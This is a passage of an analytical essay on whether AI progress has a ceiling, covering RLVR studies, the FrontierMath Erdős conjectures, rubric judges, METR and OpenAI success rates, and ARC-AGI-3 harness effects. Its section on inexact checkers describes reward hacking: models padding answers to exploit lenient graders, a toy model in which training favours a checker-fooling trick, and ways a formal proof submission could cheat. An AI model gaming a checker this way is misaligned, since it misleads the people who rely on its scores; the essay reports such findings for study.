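In the best-known reply, ProRL (2025), Liu and colleagues argue that longer training on more varied tasks does expand what a model can solve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reports that they also argue such training keeps the trained model ahead of its base model.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that both sides were partly right, because the total number of problems a model solves can fall even as it solves new ones. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after training with a standard method, a model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve, and newly solved 5.4%. Some of this change is due to chance, since a problem with a true success rate of 0.3% will appear solvable in only about half of tests with 256 attempts.

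Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* because they changed what the model trained on. A single success in eight attempts suggests a success rate of about 1/8. At that rate the model is practically certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts, so further training on it can't raise pass@256. But the training can still make the model's answers less varied, which lowers pass@256 on other problems. When the researchers trained only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

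But the gains were small. With a refined version of the method, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, or three more problems out of thirty, and hardly changed on three other tests. Chen and colleagues also suspect part of the usual rise in accuracy comes from models learning to present answers in the format the checker accepts.

Practice could give a model a new ability by making it more reliable at each of the steps involved. Suppose a problem takes four steps and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR does build new abilities this way, by improving simple steps that a model can already practise. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds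 that training changed which answers models gave but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally.

The strict claim that RLVR never takes a model past its base looks wrong, though the expansion in these experiments is modest and some of it comes with forgetting. The disagreement is also partly about what "unsolvable" means. Here it means that no solution appeared in 256 attempts, but a model that goes from one success in a billion attempts to one in ten has in practice gained a new ability. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues used only models with about seven billion, so we don't know how much the largest companies' training runs add.

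### Sixty-eight open problems

The clearest test of tasks that are checkable but unsolved comes from mathematics. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Of these, 652 were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the ones he considered hardest and most interesting, and the research organisation Epoch AI made them into a benchmark of 68 conjectures written in Lean. An AI system has to write a formal proof that a conjecture is true or false.

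In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. GPT-6 Astra did far better on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose answers were already known.

Epoch then tried larger budgets and other setups, spending over $220,000 in all, which brought the total to five. GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but it failed all 172 attempts on 56 others. If its average chance of success on those had been as high as 2% per attempt, it would have had only about a 3% chance of failing every time. RLVR on these conjectures alone would have had almost no successes to reward.

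But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that within two months, by 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release. At least five of the newly solved conjectures must be ones on which GPT-6 Astra had failed two or more times. The 17 include solutions by anyone at any cost, so the figure isn't a score. It does show that the September failures reflected the limits of one model and its budget, and that the conjectures were not out of reach for AI. In January, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) had reported that AI attempts at Erdős problems in general succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, mostly on the easier ones.

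The low scores may also understate what the models can do in mathematics, because finding a proof and writing it in Lean are separate jobs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of code to formalise, mainly because it relied on a deep result missing from Lean's library. Some of the 51 conjectures still open may have no solution of the required kind. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation can be proved from them. Premise 1 covers only tasks that have a solution, and nobody can be sure in advance that an open problem has one.

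### When the checker accepts wrong answers

The checkers discussed so far have been exact, but most are not. The harder a system optimises against an inexact checker, the more the checker's errors matter. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more simply as the idea that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If a hospital's managers reward short waiting lists, its staff can shorten them by treating patients faster or by making it harder to get on the list.

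In AI, the same problem is called *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the checker instead of doing the task. For example, a program that recognises its test cases and prints the expected outputs passes every test without solving the problem. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes reward hacking as behaviour that diverges from the intended objective because training optimises a stand-in for that objective.

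A model's score can rise while fewer of its answers are correct. Suppose a model makes an honest attempt 99% of the time and succeeds in 30% of those attempts. In the remaining 1%, it uses a trick that the checker always accepts but that never solves the task. The checker accepts 30.7% of its answers, and 29.7% are correct. Training favours the trick because it is rewarded every time, while honest attempts are rewarded only 30% of the time. Once the model uses the trick in 90% of attempts, its score is 93%, but only 3% of its answers are correct.

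Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this effect in 2022, using networks trained to score a model's answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) cites their work among experiments in which stronger optimisation, or a more capable model, widened the gap between the score and the quality it was meant to measure. This is a problem for the no-ceiling argument, which depends on more optimisation and more capable models.

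Outside the laboratory, researchers often can't measure the gap because they have no true score to compare with. For *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly. They weakened the checker in seven realistic ways, trained models against each weakened version, and also scored every attempt with the exact checker. Models exploited the lenient checkers by padding their answers. With one of these checkers, the flawed score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The fall was modest and the test had only 96 cases, but someone who saw only the 0.940 would not have known that quality had dropped. By auditing the checker beforehand and running a short pilot, the researchers could predict what kind of failure a run would produce.

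Where no exact checker exists, developers can compare the training checker with a better one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading AI models as the reference and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Even this panel can be wrong, since its members agree with human graders only about as well as human graders agree with one another.

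Formal proofs are much safer, but only if the system that checks them is carefully engineered. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a submission could cheat by proving a statement that merely resembles the conjecture, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or assuming the result as an axiom. Their proof checker blocks all three. Another benchmark of open problems has a separate checking program for each problem. In July 2026 its makers removed two problems because the programs for them were not good enough at recognising correct solutions.

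### What survives of the first premise

Premise 1 is too strong. A safer version is that AI systems come to solve a checkable task if they succeed often enough along the way to learn how to reach the answer, and if the checker stays accurate while they optimise against it. Factoring large numbers seems to fail the first condition, and many everyday checkers fail the second.

This version is hard to apply because nobody knows how to tell beforehand which tasks meet the first condition. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures for their difficulty, yet a quarter of them had been resolved by the end of October. Repeated failure is weak evidence that a task will stay unsolved, though a long record of solved benchmarks doesn't guarantee success on the next one.

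Taken literally, the claim that no test stays unsolved is probably false. Anyone could publish a benchmark that consists of factoring a thousand 617-digit numbers, each the product of two large primes, and there is no good reason to expect an AI system on ordinary computers ever to do well on it. But people can't do this task either. The claim is much better supported for checkable tasks that people can already do, because a model can learn to imitate their solutions, and even occasional success gives training the first correct answers it needs.

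## Whether gains carry over to work that is hard to check

Premise 2 is that the tasks that matter are checkable, or that gains on checkable tasks transfer to the ones that aren't. Much ordinary work makes this doubtful. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with clear goals, while a task at work often depends on other tasks and other people. The goal may be vague at the start and change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Lee adds that human workers are also hard to judge in these situations.

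In June 2026, Anthropic suggested in *When AI builds itself* that the abilities people can measure improve along the same curve, so it is natural to expect other abilities to follow. Toby Ord replied that month that hard-to-check tasks may follow a different curve, with a lower plateau. That would defeat the no-ceiling conclusion for a large share of the work people do, whereas a delay in progress on those tasks would only postpone it.

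### Making more work checkable

Many tasks without an answer key still have features that someone can check. Suppose a company wants a model to write market reports. An expert writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points: 3 for covering the largest competitors, 3 for citing a source for each sales figure, 2 for stating the main risk and 2 for a recommendation that follows from the evidence. A second model, the *judge*, reads each report and decides which criteria it meets. A report with 7 of the 10 points earns a reward of 0.7, and training then proceeds as in RLVR.

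The judge can make many mistakes without ruining the training, provided they are random. Suppose a simpler judge, which only accepts or rejects, wrongly rejects a share *a* of good answers and wrongly accepts a share *b* of bad ones. The average reward is then 1 − *a* for a good answer and *b* for a bad one. In the toy model used earlier for RLVR, the push towards success shrinks from *p*(1 − *p*) to (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*(1 − *p*). If both error rates are 20%, the model still learns in the right direction, but at 60% of the normal speed.

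Systematic errors by the judge do far more damage than random ones because they lead to reward hacking. If the judge tends to accept confident recommendations based on weak evidence, training produces more of them. Comparing the judge with a better one can reveal the pattern, but for work that is hard to check, developers soon have no better judge to use.

Judge error can also create the appearance of a plateau. If a judge wrongly rejects 20% of good reports, even a flawless writer can score no higher than 80%. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) notes growing evidence that some apparent benchmark plateaus come from judge error or other limits of measurement, and that the systems themselves may not have reached a ceiling.

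A rubric covers only what its author thought of. The market report might satisfy every criterion and still miss a company that is about to enter the market. For some work, we also find out too late whether it was good. A research proposal can score well on a rubric for having a plausible plan and good references, but it may take years to learn whether the direction was worth choosing, as with the diet trial in the first section.

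Developers can also build a simulated workplace. They give the model copies of the documents, email and software that a worker would use, and other models may play the customers. A program then checks the result. If the job was to refund a customer, the program checks that the money reached the right account and that no other account changed. This works for long tasks with many steps, and the model can practise them thousands of times.

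What the model learns then depends on what the developers chose to simulate. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of the ways its test tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. The model has no other agents to compete or coordinate with, it rarely has to use a limited resource sparingly, and few of the tasks have severe consequences for a mistake. A simulated workplace can easily have the same gaps. Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. That seems too strong, because a model that fails the simplified version of a task is unlikely to manage the real one, though success on the simplified version doesn't establish that a model can do the real one.

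Even in programming, where the checks are good, they can miss a lot. Many of the fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged into the actual software, according to a research note listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Tests don't usually measure whether code is readable or fits the rest of the project.

### Transfer from checkable tasks

Gains could carry over to work that is hard to check because a model uses the same network for every task. Practice at mathematics may make it more likely to check its own work, notice a contradiction or abandon an approach that isn't working, and those habits would also help with a budget or a legal argument. But a model that has practised only on problems with one definite answer may pick up harmful habits, such as rushing to give an answer when a client hasn't yet decided what they want.

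Only part of a gain carries over, even between very similar tasks. In the training run by Yue and colleagues described earlier, accuracy rose only a little over half as much on new olympiad problems as on the practised ones, although both sets had the same subject and kind of answer. Writing a business plan has much less in common with the practised problems than the new olympiad problems did.

The best example of transfer comes from before RLVR. A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, more exactly the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. This is an ideal checkable task, because the text itself contains the answer. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, reports how well successive models do it. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that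 actually came next. Lower is better:

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fluent in conversation | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4, good at reasoning step by step | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |

The last column is *e* raised to minus the log-perplexity, assuming natural logarithms. The models' abilities changed enormously as their score on one narrow prediction task rose by ten percentage points. The essay argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the model already has. This fits the finding of Yue and colleagues that RLVR made a model more reliable at problems its base model could already solve.

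Practice on a checkable task could plausibly improve hard-to-check work. Fluent conversation is hard to score, yet it emerged from training that scored only predictions. But by the essay's own account, nobody could tell in advance which ability would appear at which level. The newest abilities it mentions are in cybersecurity and mathematics, where success is comparatively easy to check. Its figures measure prediction on OpenAI's own code, so they don't track the quality of a novel or a marketing plan.

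It is less clear whether RLVR itself transfers to hard-to-check work. Amodei says he already sees substantial generalisation, but outsiders can't easily confirm it. If a new model writes better memos, it may have transferred skills from mathematics, or its developers may have trained it on memos graded with a rubric. A clean test would be to train a copy of a model further on mathematics only, then have experts rate memos from the original and the copy without knowing which wrote which. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl found the most striking gains in fields where answers are easy to verify. They also warned that developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use.

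### METR's judgement tasks

METR has begun to test work that depends on judgement. Its study *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) covers abilities that matter for automating AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgement tasks.

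In one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's employees considered none of them useful. In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. The same study found that some other AI capabilities were still improving exponentially.

Models still improved on the design task. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness or the two statements cover different sets of designs. Newsroom America doesn't explain which. It also gives no numbers for either task, so its report shows only the direction of change and the rough level of performance.

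Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so tests of how well a model judges them usually compare its ratings with people's. METR (2026) used a dataset of rated arguments in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. A test like this can show that a model's judgement is worse than people's, but it is poor at showing that it is better, because a model that identified a flaw the raters had missed would lose points for disagreeing with them.

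Designing evaluations matters beyond AI research because it is how people make work checkable. If models become good at it, they could write the rubrics and build the simulated workplaces that the next models train on. As long as their designs are of little use, the supply of new checkable tasks depends on human experts.

METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

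### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have started to publish how often their agents (models that work on their own with tools) succeed at tasks that employees needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

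The rates vary widely by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
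|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Agents do worst at software that runs a model, which is easy to check because it either returns the right output at an acceptable speed or doesn't. They do well at communication, which is much harder to score. This order suggests that checkability alone doesn't decide what AI can do. One possible reason for it is that the software is large and complicated while a message is short. Another is that people accept a summary with a small error, while the same error would stop a program from working. If so, the high rates for softer work partly reflect lenient checking. TechRadar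 notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that people need substantial effort to correct.

OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The figures understate progress if staff hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, and overstate it if staff learn to hand over only what the agents do well.

People still make most of the choices about what to research. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, though one said that an agent had contributed important ones. The researchers also consider themselves better than the agents at picking research directions, but one of them wasn't at all sure this would last. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes earlier data in which agents increasingly contributed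 to every stage of research between January and August, but still rarely did high-level planning.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses the OpenAI figures and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate practical ability. He converts model scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into the time horizons METR would be expected to measure at 80% success. These are 33 times as long as the 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. When he instead uses the estimated frontier horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, the ratios are 133 and 177. Those ratios imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google.

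Naam attributes much of this to the bias towards easily checked tasks, which Wei also noted in benchmarks. Naam also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

The choice of 80% matters a lot here. METR finds horizons by fitting an S-shaped curve to success rates, and one can do the same very roughly with OpenAI's two pairs of figures. Assume that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and that each doubling of length divides the odds of success by the same factor. This gives:

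| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are a long extrapolation from two points, though the October figure is close to Naam's. At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, slightly slower than the four months Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, but at 80% it hardly changed. The same data can therefore support the claim that practical ability is growing almost as fast as benchmark ability or that it is barely growing, depending on the success rate used. For an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised, the 80% level is more relevant, and even that may be too low.

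One of the three objections Naam answers in an addendum is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. This has some merit, because his largest ratios depend on converting one kind of score into another. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could be true, but it wouldn't explain why OpenAI's models do so much worse on OpenAI's work than you'd expect from their benchmark scores.

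The third objection, which could explain a good deal, is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't access, or to confirm an idea that is false. A benchmark designer would normally remove such tasks. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length.

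The hours may not be comparable either. METR timed human contractors who were new to each task, while an OpenAI employee knows the code and the colleagues. If a newcomer needs four times as long as an insider, that alone would make the benchmark horizon four times as long. These objections could shrink Naam's ratios considerably, but only all of them together, with generous assumptions, could account for a factor of 33. He is therefore probably right that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how long an agent can work alone in a real company.

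A similar gap appears in the software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. This could happen even if AI is very good at coding, because coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it makes up 36% of that work and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The total work falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of what it was, so the same people can release 30% more. The rest of the work is largely deciding what to build, reviewing it and agreeing that it is ready, and success at these tasks is harder to define.

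### A later curve or a lower one

AI's weaker performance on work that is hard to check doesn't show that such work has a lower ceiling. Erdil collects forecasts that went wrong because the forecasters imagined only a better version of the AI of their day. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do omits programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation. The economists who described AI as "prediction machines" expected it to make predictions cheap, shortly before it began generating text and images.

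Frey and Osborne forecast that, besides explicit rules, computers would need tasks whose criteria for success "are quantifiable and can readily be evaluated". This is close to Wei's law, but it was a poor guide to the following decade, because models that learned from text picked up many skills for which nobody had written a measure of success.

Erdil makes the same complaint about Daron Acemoglu's more recent estimate that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of work exposed to language models (about 20%) by the share of that work that would be worth automating (23%) and by the saving on those tasks (about 15%). Erdil finds this reasonable for "LLMs, but better", but objects that it leaves out whatever AI will do in ten years that it can't do at all today.

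He does endorse extrapolation for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level. For the others he returns to the human brain, and supposes that finding a learning algorithm as good as the brain's could take anything up to evolution's 10^45 operations. A thousandfold increase from 10^30 by 2030 would cover three of the fifteen remaining orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of finding one by then. He halves this to 10% for safety, though he thinks the true figure is significantly higher. This is an argument that AI will eventually do hard-to-check work, but it gives little reason to expect that in the next few years. His failed forecasts show that present weaknesses are bad evidence of permanent ones, but not that any particular weakness will go away.

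METR's studies of programmers are an example of practical gains that lagged behind benchmark gains and then caught up. AI models from early 2025 did well on coding benchmarks but slowed down experienced developers who used them. METR's later data suggest that newer models speed developers up. The true speedup is probably larger than METR measured, because some developers declined to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

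It is very hard to tell a delay from a lower ceiling early on. Progress on a benchmark often follows an S-curve, which begins by growing at a constant rate. In that phase, halving the ceiling has the same effect as starting one doubling later. The table compares two invented kinds of work whose scores both begin near 2% and at first double about every six months:

| Year | Score if the ceiling is 100% | Score if the ceiling is 50% |
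|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 2 | 24% | 20% |
| 3 | 56% | 36% |
| 4 | 84% | 46% |

For the first year, nobody could tell progress on the two kinds of work apart, and after two years the difference is still smaller than the error in many evaluations. Their yearly gains eventually distinguish them, because an S-curve rises fastest at half its ceiling. Progress on the first kind of work, with a ceiling of 100%, speeds up until it reaches 50%, while progress on the second, with a ceiling of 50%, starts to slow at 25%.

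Shrinking yearly gains on hard-to-check work would suggest a lower ceiling if scores were still far below those of competent people and the same models kept improving at checkable tasks. If the gains kept growing until models came close to the human level, progress on this work would only have lagged behind. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to keep the set of tasks fixed for several years. Graders would have to rate old models, new models and human experts together without knowing which was which, because their standards might otherwise rise as they got used to better work. Researchers could also use the experts' scores to check whether the grading was holding the results down.

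Neither METR's ratings nor OpenAI's success rates meet these conditions. Both are still rising, which is consistent with hard-to-check work catching up later, but also with it levelling off at a lower point. Even a clear slowdown would only show the limit of the methods in use at the time. A forecaster in 2016 could have drawn a flattening curve for machine-written prose, but it would not have predicted the language models that came a few years later.

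## The argument that current systems lack an ability that tests miss

Some researchers think that AI does worse at open-ended work because current systems lack an ability that people have, and that more training of the same kind won't supply it. If so, test scores could keep rising without systems gaining that ability. The best-known attempt to test for such a missing ability is ARC-AGI, François Chollet's series of puzzles. The results partly support this view, since systems with excellent scores on one version failed almost completely on the next. But developers closed the gap between those scores within months.

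### Approximation, adaptability and learning on the job

The sceptics disagree about what is missing. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that language models produce ever better statistical approximations of intelligent behaviour, which people mistake for general intelligence. They reserve that term for flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. They argue that benchmarks give little evidence of such competence because each one tests a narrow skill and developers increasingly train on material that resembles the test.

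More fundamentally, they argue that two minds can give the same answer for different reasons. In the 1960s psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones the birds had never seen. That doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly about anything else. In a more recent experiment, language models often agreed with people about how reliable a news source was. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

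A difference in the underlying process limits what AI can do only if it leads to different results somewhere. The news experiment found a difference in results, so this version of the argument can be tested. If it is right, models should fall further behind people as the evidence gets poorer and the situation less familiar. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, which is weaker. It includes Acemoglu's forecast of a small economic gain, but a forecast can't show that AI lacks an ability.

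In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), who include the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, don't think people are general either. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. The researchers would rather judge an AI system by how fast it learns new tasks. They think learning fast probably requires a *world model*, an internal model of how actions change a situation, which lets the system try out plans before acting. They doubt that predicting one token after another is a good way to build one.

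One argument for a ceiling uses a formula from a 2024 lecture by LeCun. If a model gets each token wrong with probability *e*, and a single wrong token ruins the answer, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens but only 0.005% for 10,000. The formula assumes that the model never repairs a mistake. If it notices and fixes 99 errors out of 100, the effective error rate is 0.001%, and 10,000 tokens come out right about 90% of the time. Anthropic's agents wrote about 13 million lines of formal proof for Fermat's Last Theorem, with a checker to catch their errors. So the formula doesn't limit how long a task AI can do, although uncaught errors still accumulate.

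Dwarkesh Patel's objection comes from spending perhaps a hundred hours building small tools with the models to help produce his podcast. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) concluded that the models lack *continual learning*, or lasting improvement from experience. He compares using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written advice to the next one. No student would learn to play this way. A model can pick up his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends.

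In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) adds that AI companies' spending suggests they don't expect this to change soon. They pay for practice environments that teach models to use a browser or build a spreadsheet, which would be pointless if the models were about to learn such things on the job. One reply is that it's cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but says most jobs depend on local knowledge. He describes a biologist deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Developers could easily train a model for that task, but not for every such task in every laboratory.

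### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet made this kind of objection precise in 2019. He distinguished skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills given what it already knew and how much experience it has had. Suppose two people who started with the same knowledge play a card game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten thousand. They have the same skill, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A benchmark score doesn't distinguish between them, because developers can raise a system's skill by giving it more practice.

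Chollet therefore made every ARC-AGI task different. In ARC-AGI-1, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a surprising advance and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities "will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

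ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that need several steps of reasoning. OpenAI's o3 scored only 3%, as reported in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90%, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, suspects that these scores are partly the result of practice. Its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a Google model that used ARC's scheme for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the scheme. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles and practise on millions of them, so a new test puzzle may closely resemble one the model has already practised on.

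The next version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published before the release, listed exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment as the abilities the games would require.

The score depends on how few moves a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as (human moves / AI moves)², with a maximum of 100%. An agent that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. At launch, the human figure was that of the second-best of ten first-time players, so a typical person doesn't score 100%, even though people have solved every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates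 that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, far below the 90% or more that Alberto assumes.

### What the harness gap means

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to almost perfect in about six months. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the Claude Opus 5 figure from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

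| Date (2026) | System | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best at launch | Standard | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |

The harness is the software around the model, and it controls what information carries over from one move to the next. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result in July, it found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest moves as well. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised long histories, and the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

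In September, ARC Prize tested Astra with both the standard harness and the provider adapter. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's method of summarising. Memory mattered more than extra thinking. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% with the standard harness at the maximum setting.

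Neither harness contains hints about the games, and the adapter uses general features that any OpenAI customer can switch on, so the gap doesn't come from human help with the games. Hand-made harnesses can include such help. With one, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder.

The standard harness is fairer for comparing models because every model gets the same interface, so Astra's 62.7% should be compared with Sol's 7.8%. The widely shared comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% mixes the two harnesses. If the aim is to compare Astra with people playing under similar conditions, I would give the adapter score more weight, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago.

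ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness, where part of the challenge is deciding what to write down.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It also turned the unfamiliar games into compact symbolic notes on where the objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. These notes are a kind of world model, produced by a language model. They don't refute LeCun, because his main concern is the physical world, which is far less predictable than games played on a grid with 16 colours.

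The result also doesn't settle whether Astra is as intelligent as a person by Chollet's definition. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves from the start of each game but doesn't account for what the player learned beforehand. If a developer had trained a model on thousands of invented games, the model might need very few moves in a new one, just as an experienced card player quickly picks up a new card game. The test doesn't account for computing costs either. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would be about $139 a game even if it had covered all 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

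### Which forecasts came true

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. It also points out that it said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. That statement doesn't fit easily with how Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described the test in April. But Semafor also reported Chollet's view that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, and ARC Prize accepted the result as meaningful progress.

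Some of the sceptics' forecasts are specific enough to check. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion with intenex quotes one that Chollet made in February 2026, before the test's release.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI will saturate ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", faster if companies target it (Chollet) | February 2026 | 99.9% with the adapter after about seven months, though 62.7% with the standard harness |
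| AI will go on needing more moves than people, even in games it can solve (ARC Prize) | Before the launch in March 2026 | Wrong by September |
| Even odds that AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028 (Patel) | June 2025 | Not yet due |
| Even odds that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032 (Patel) | June 2025 | Not yet due |

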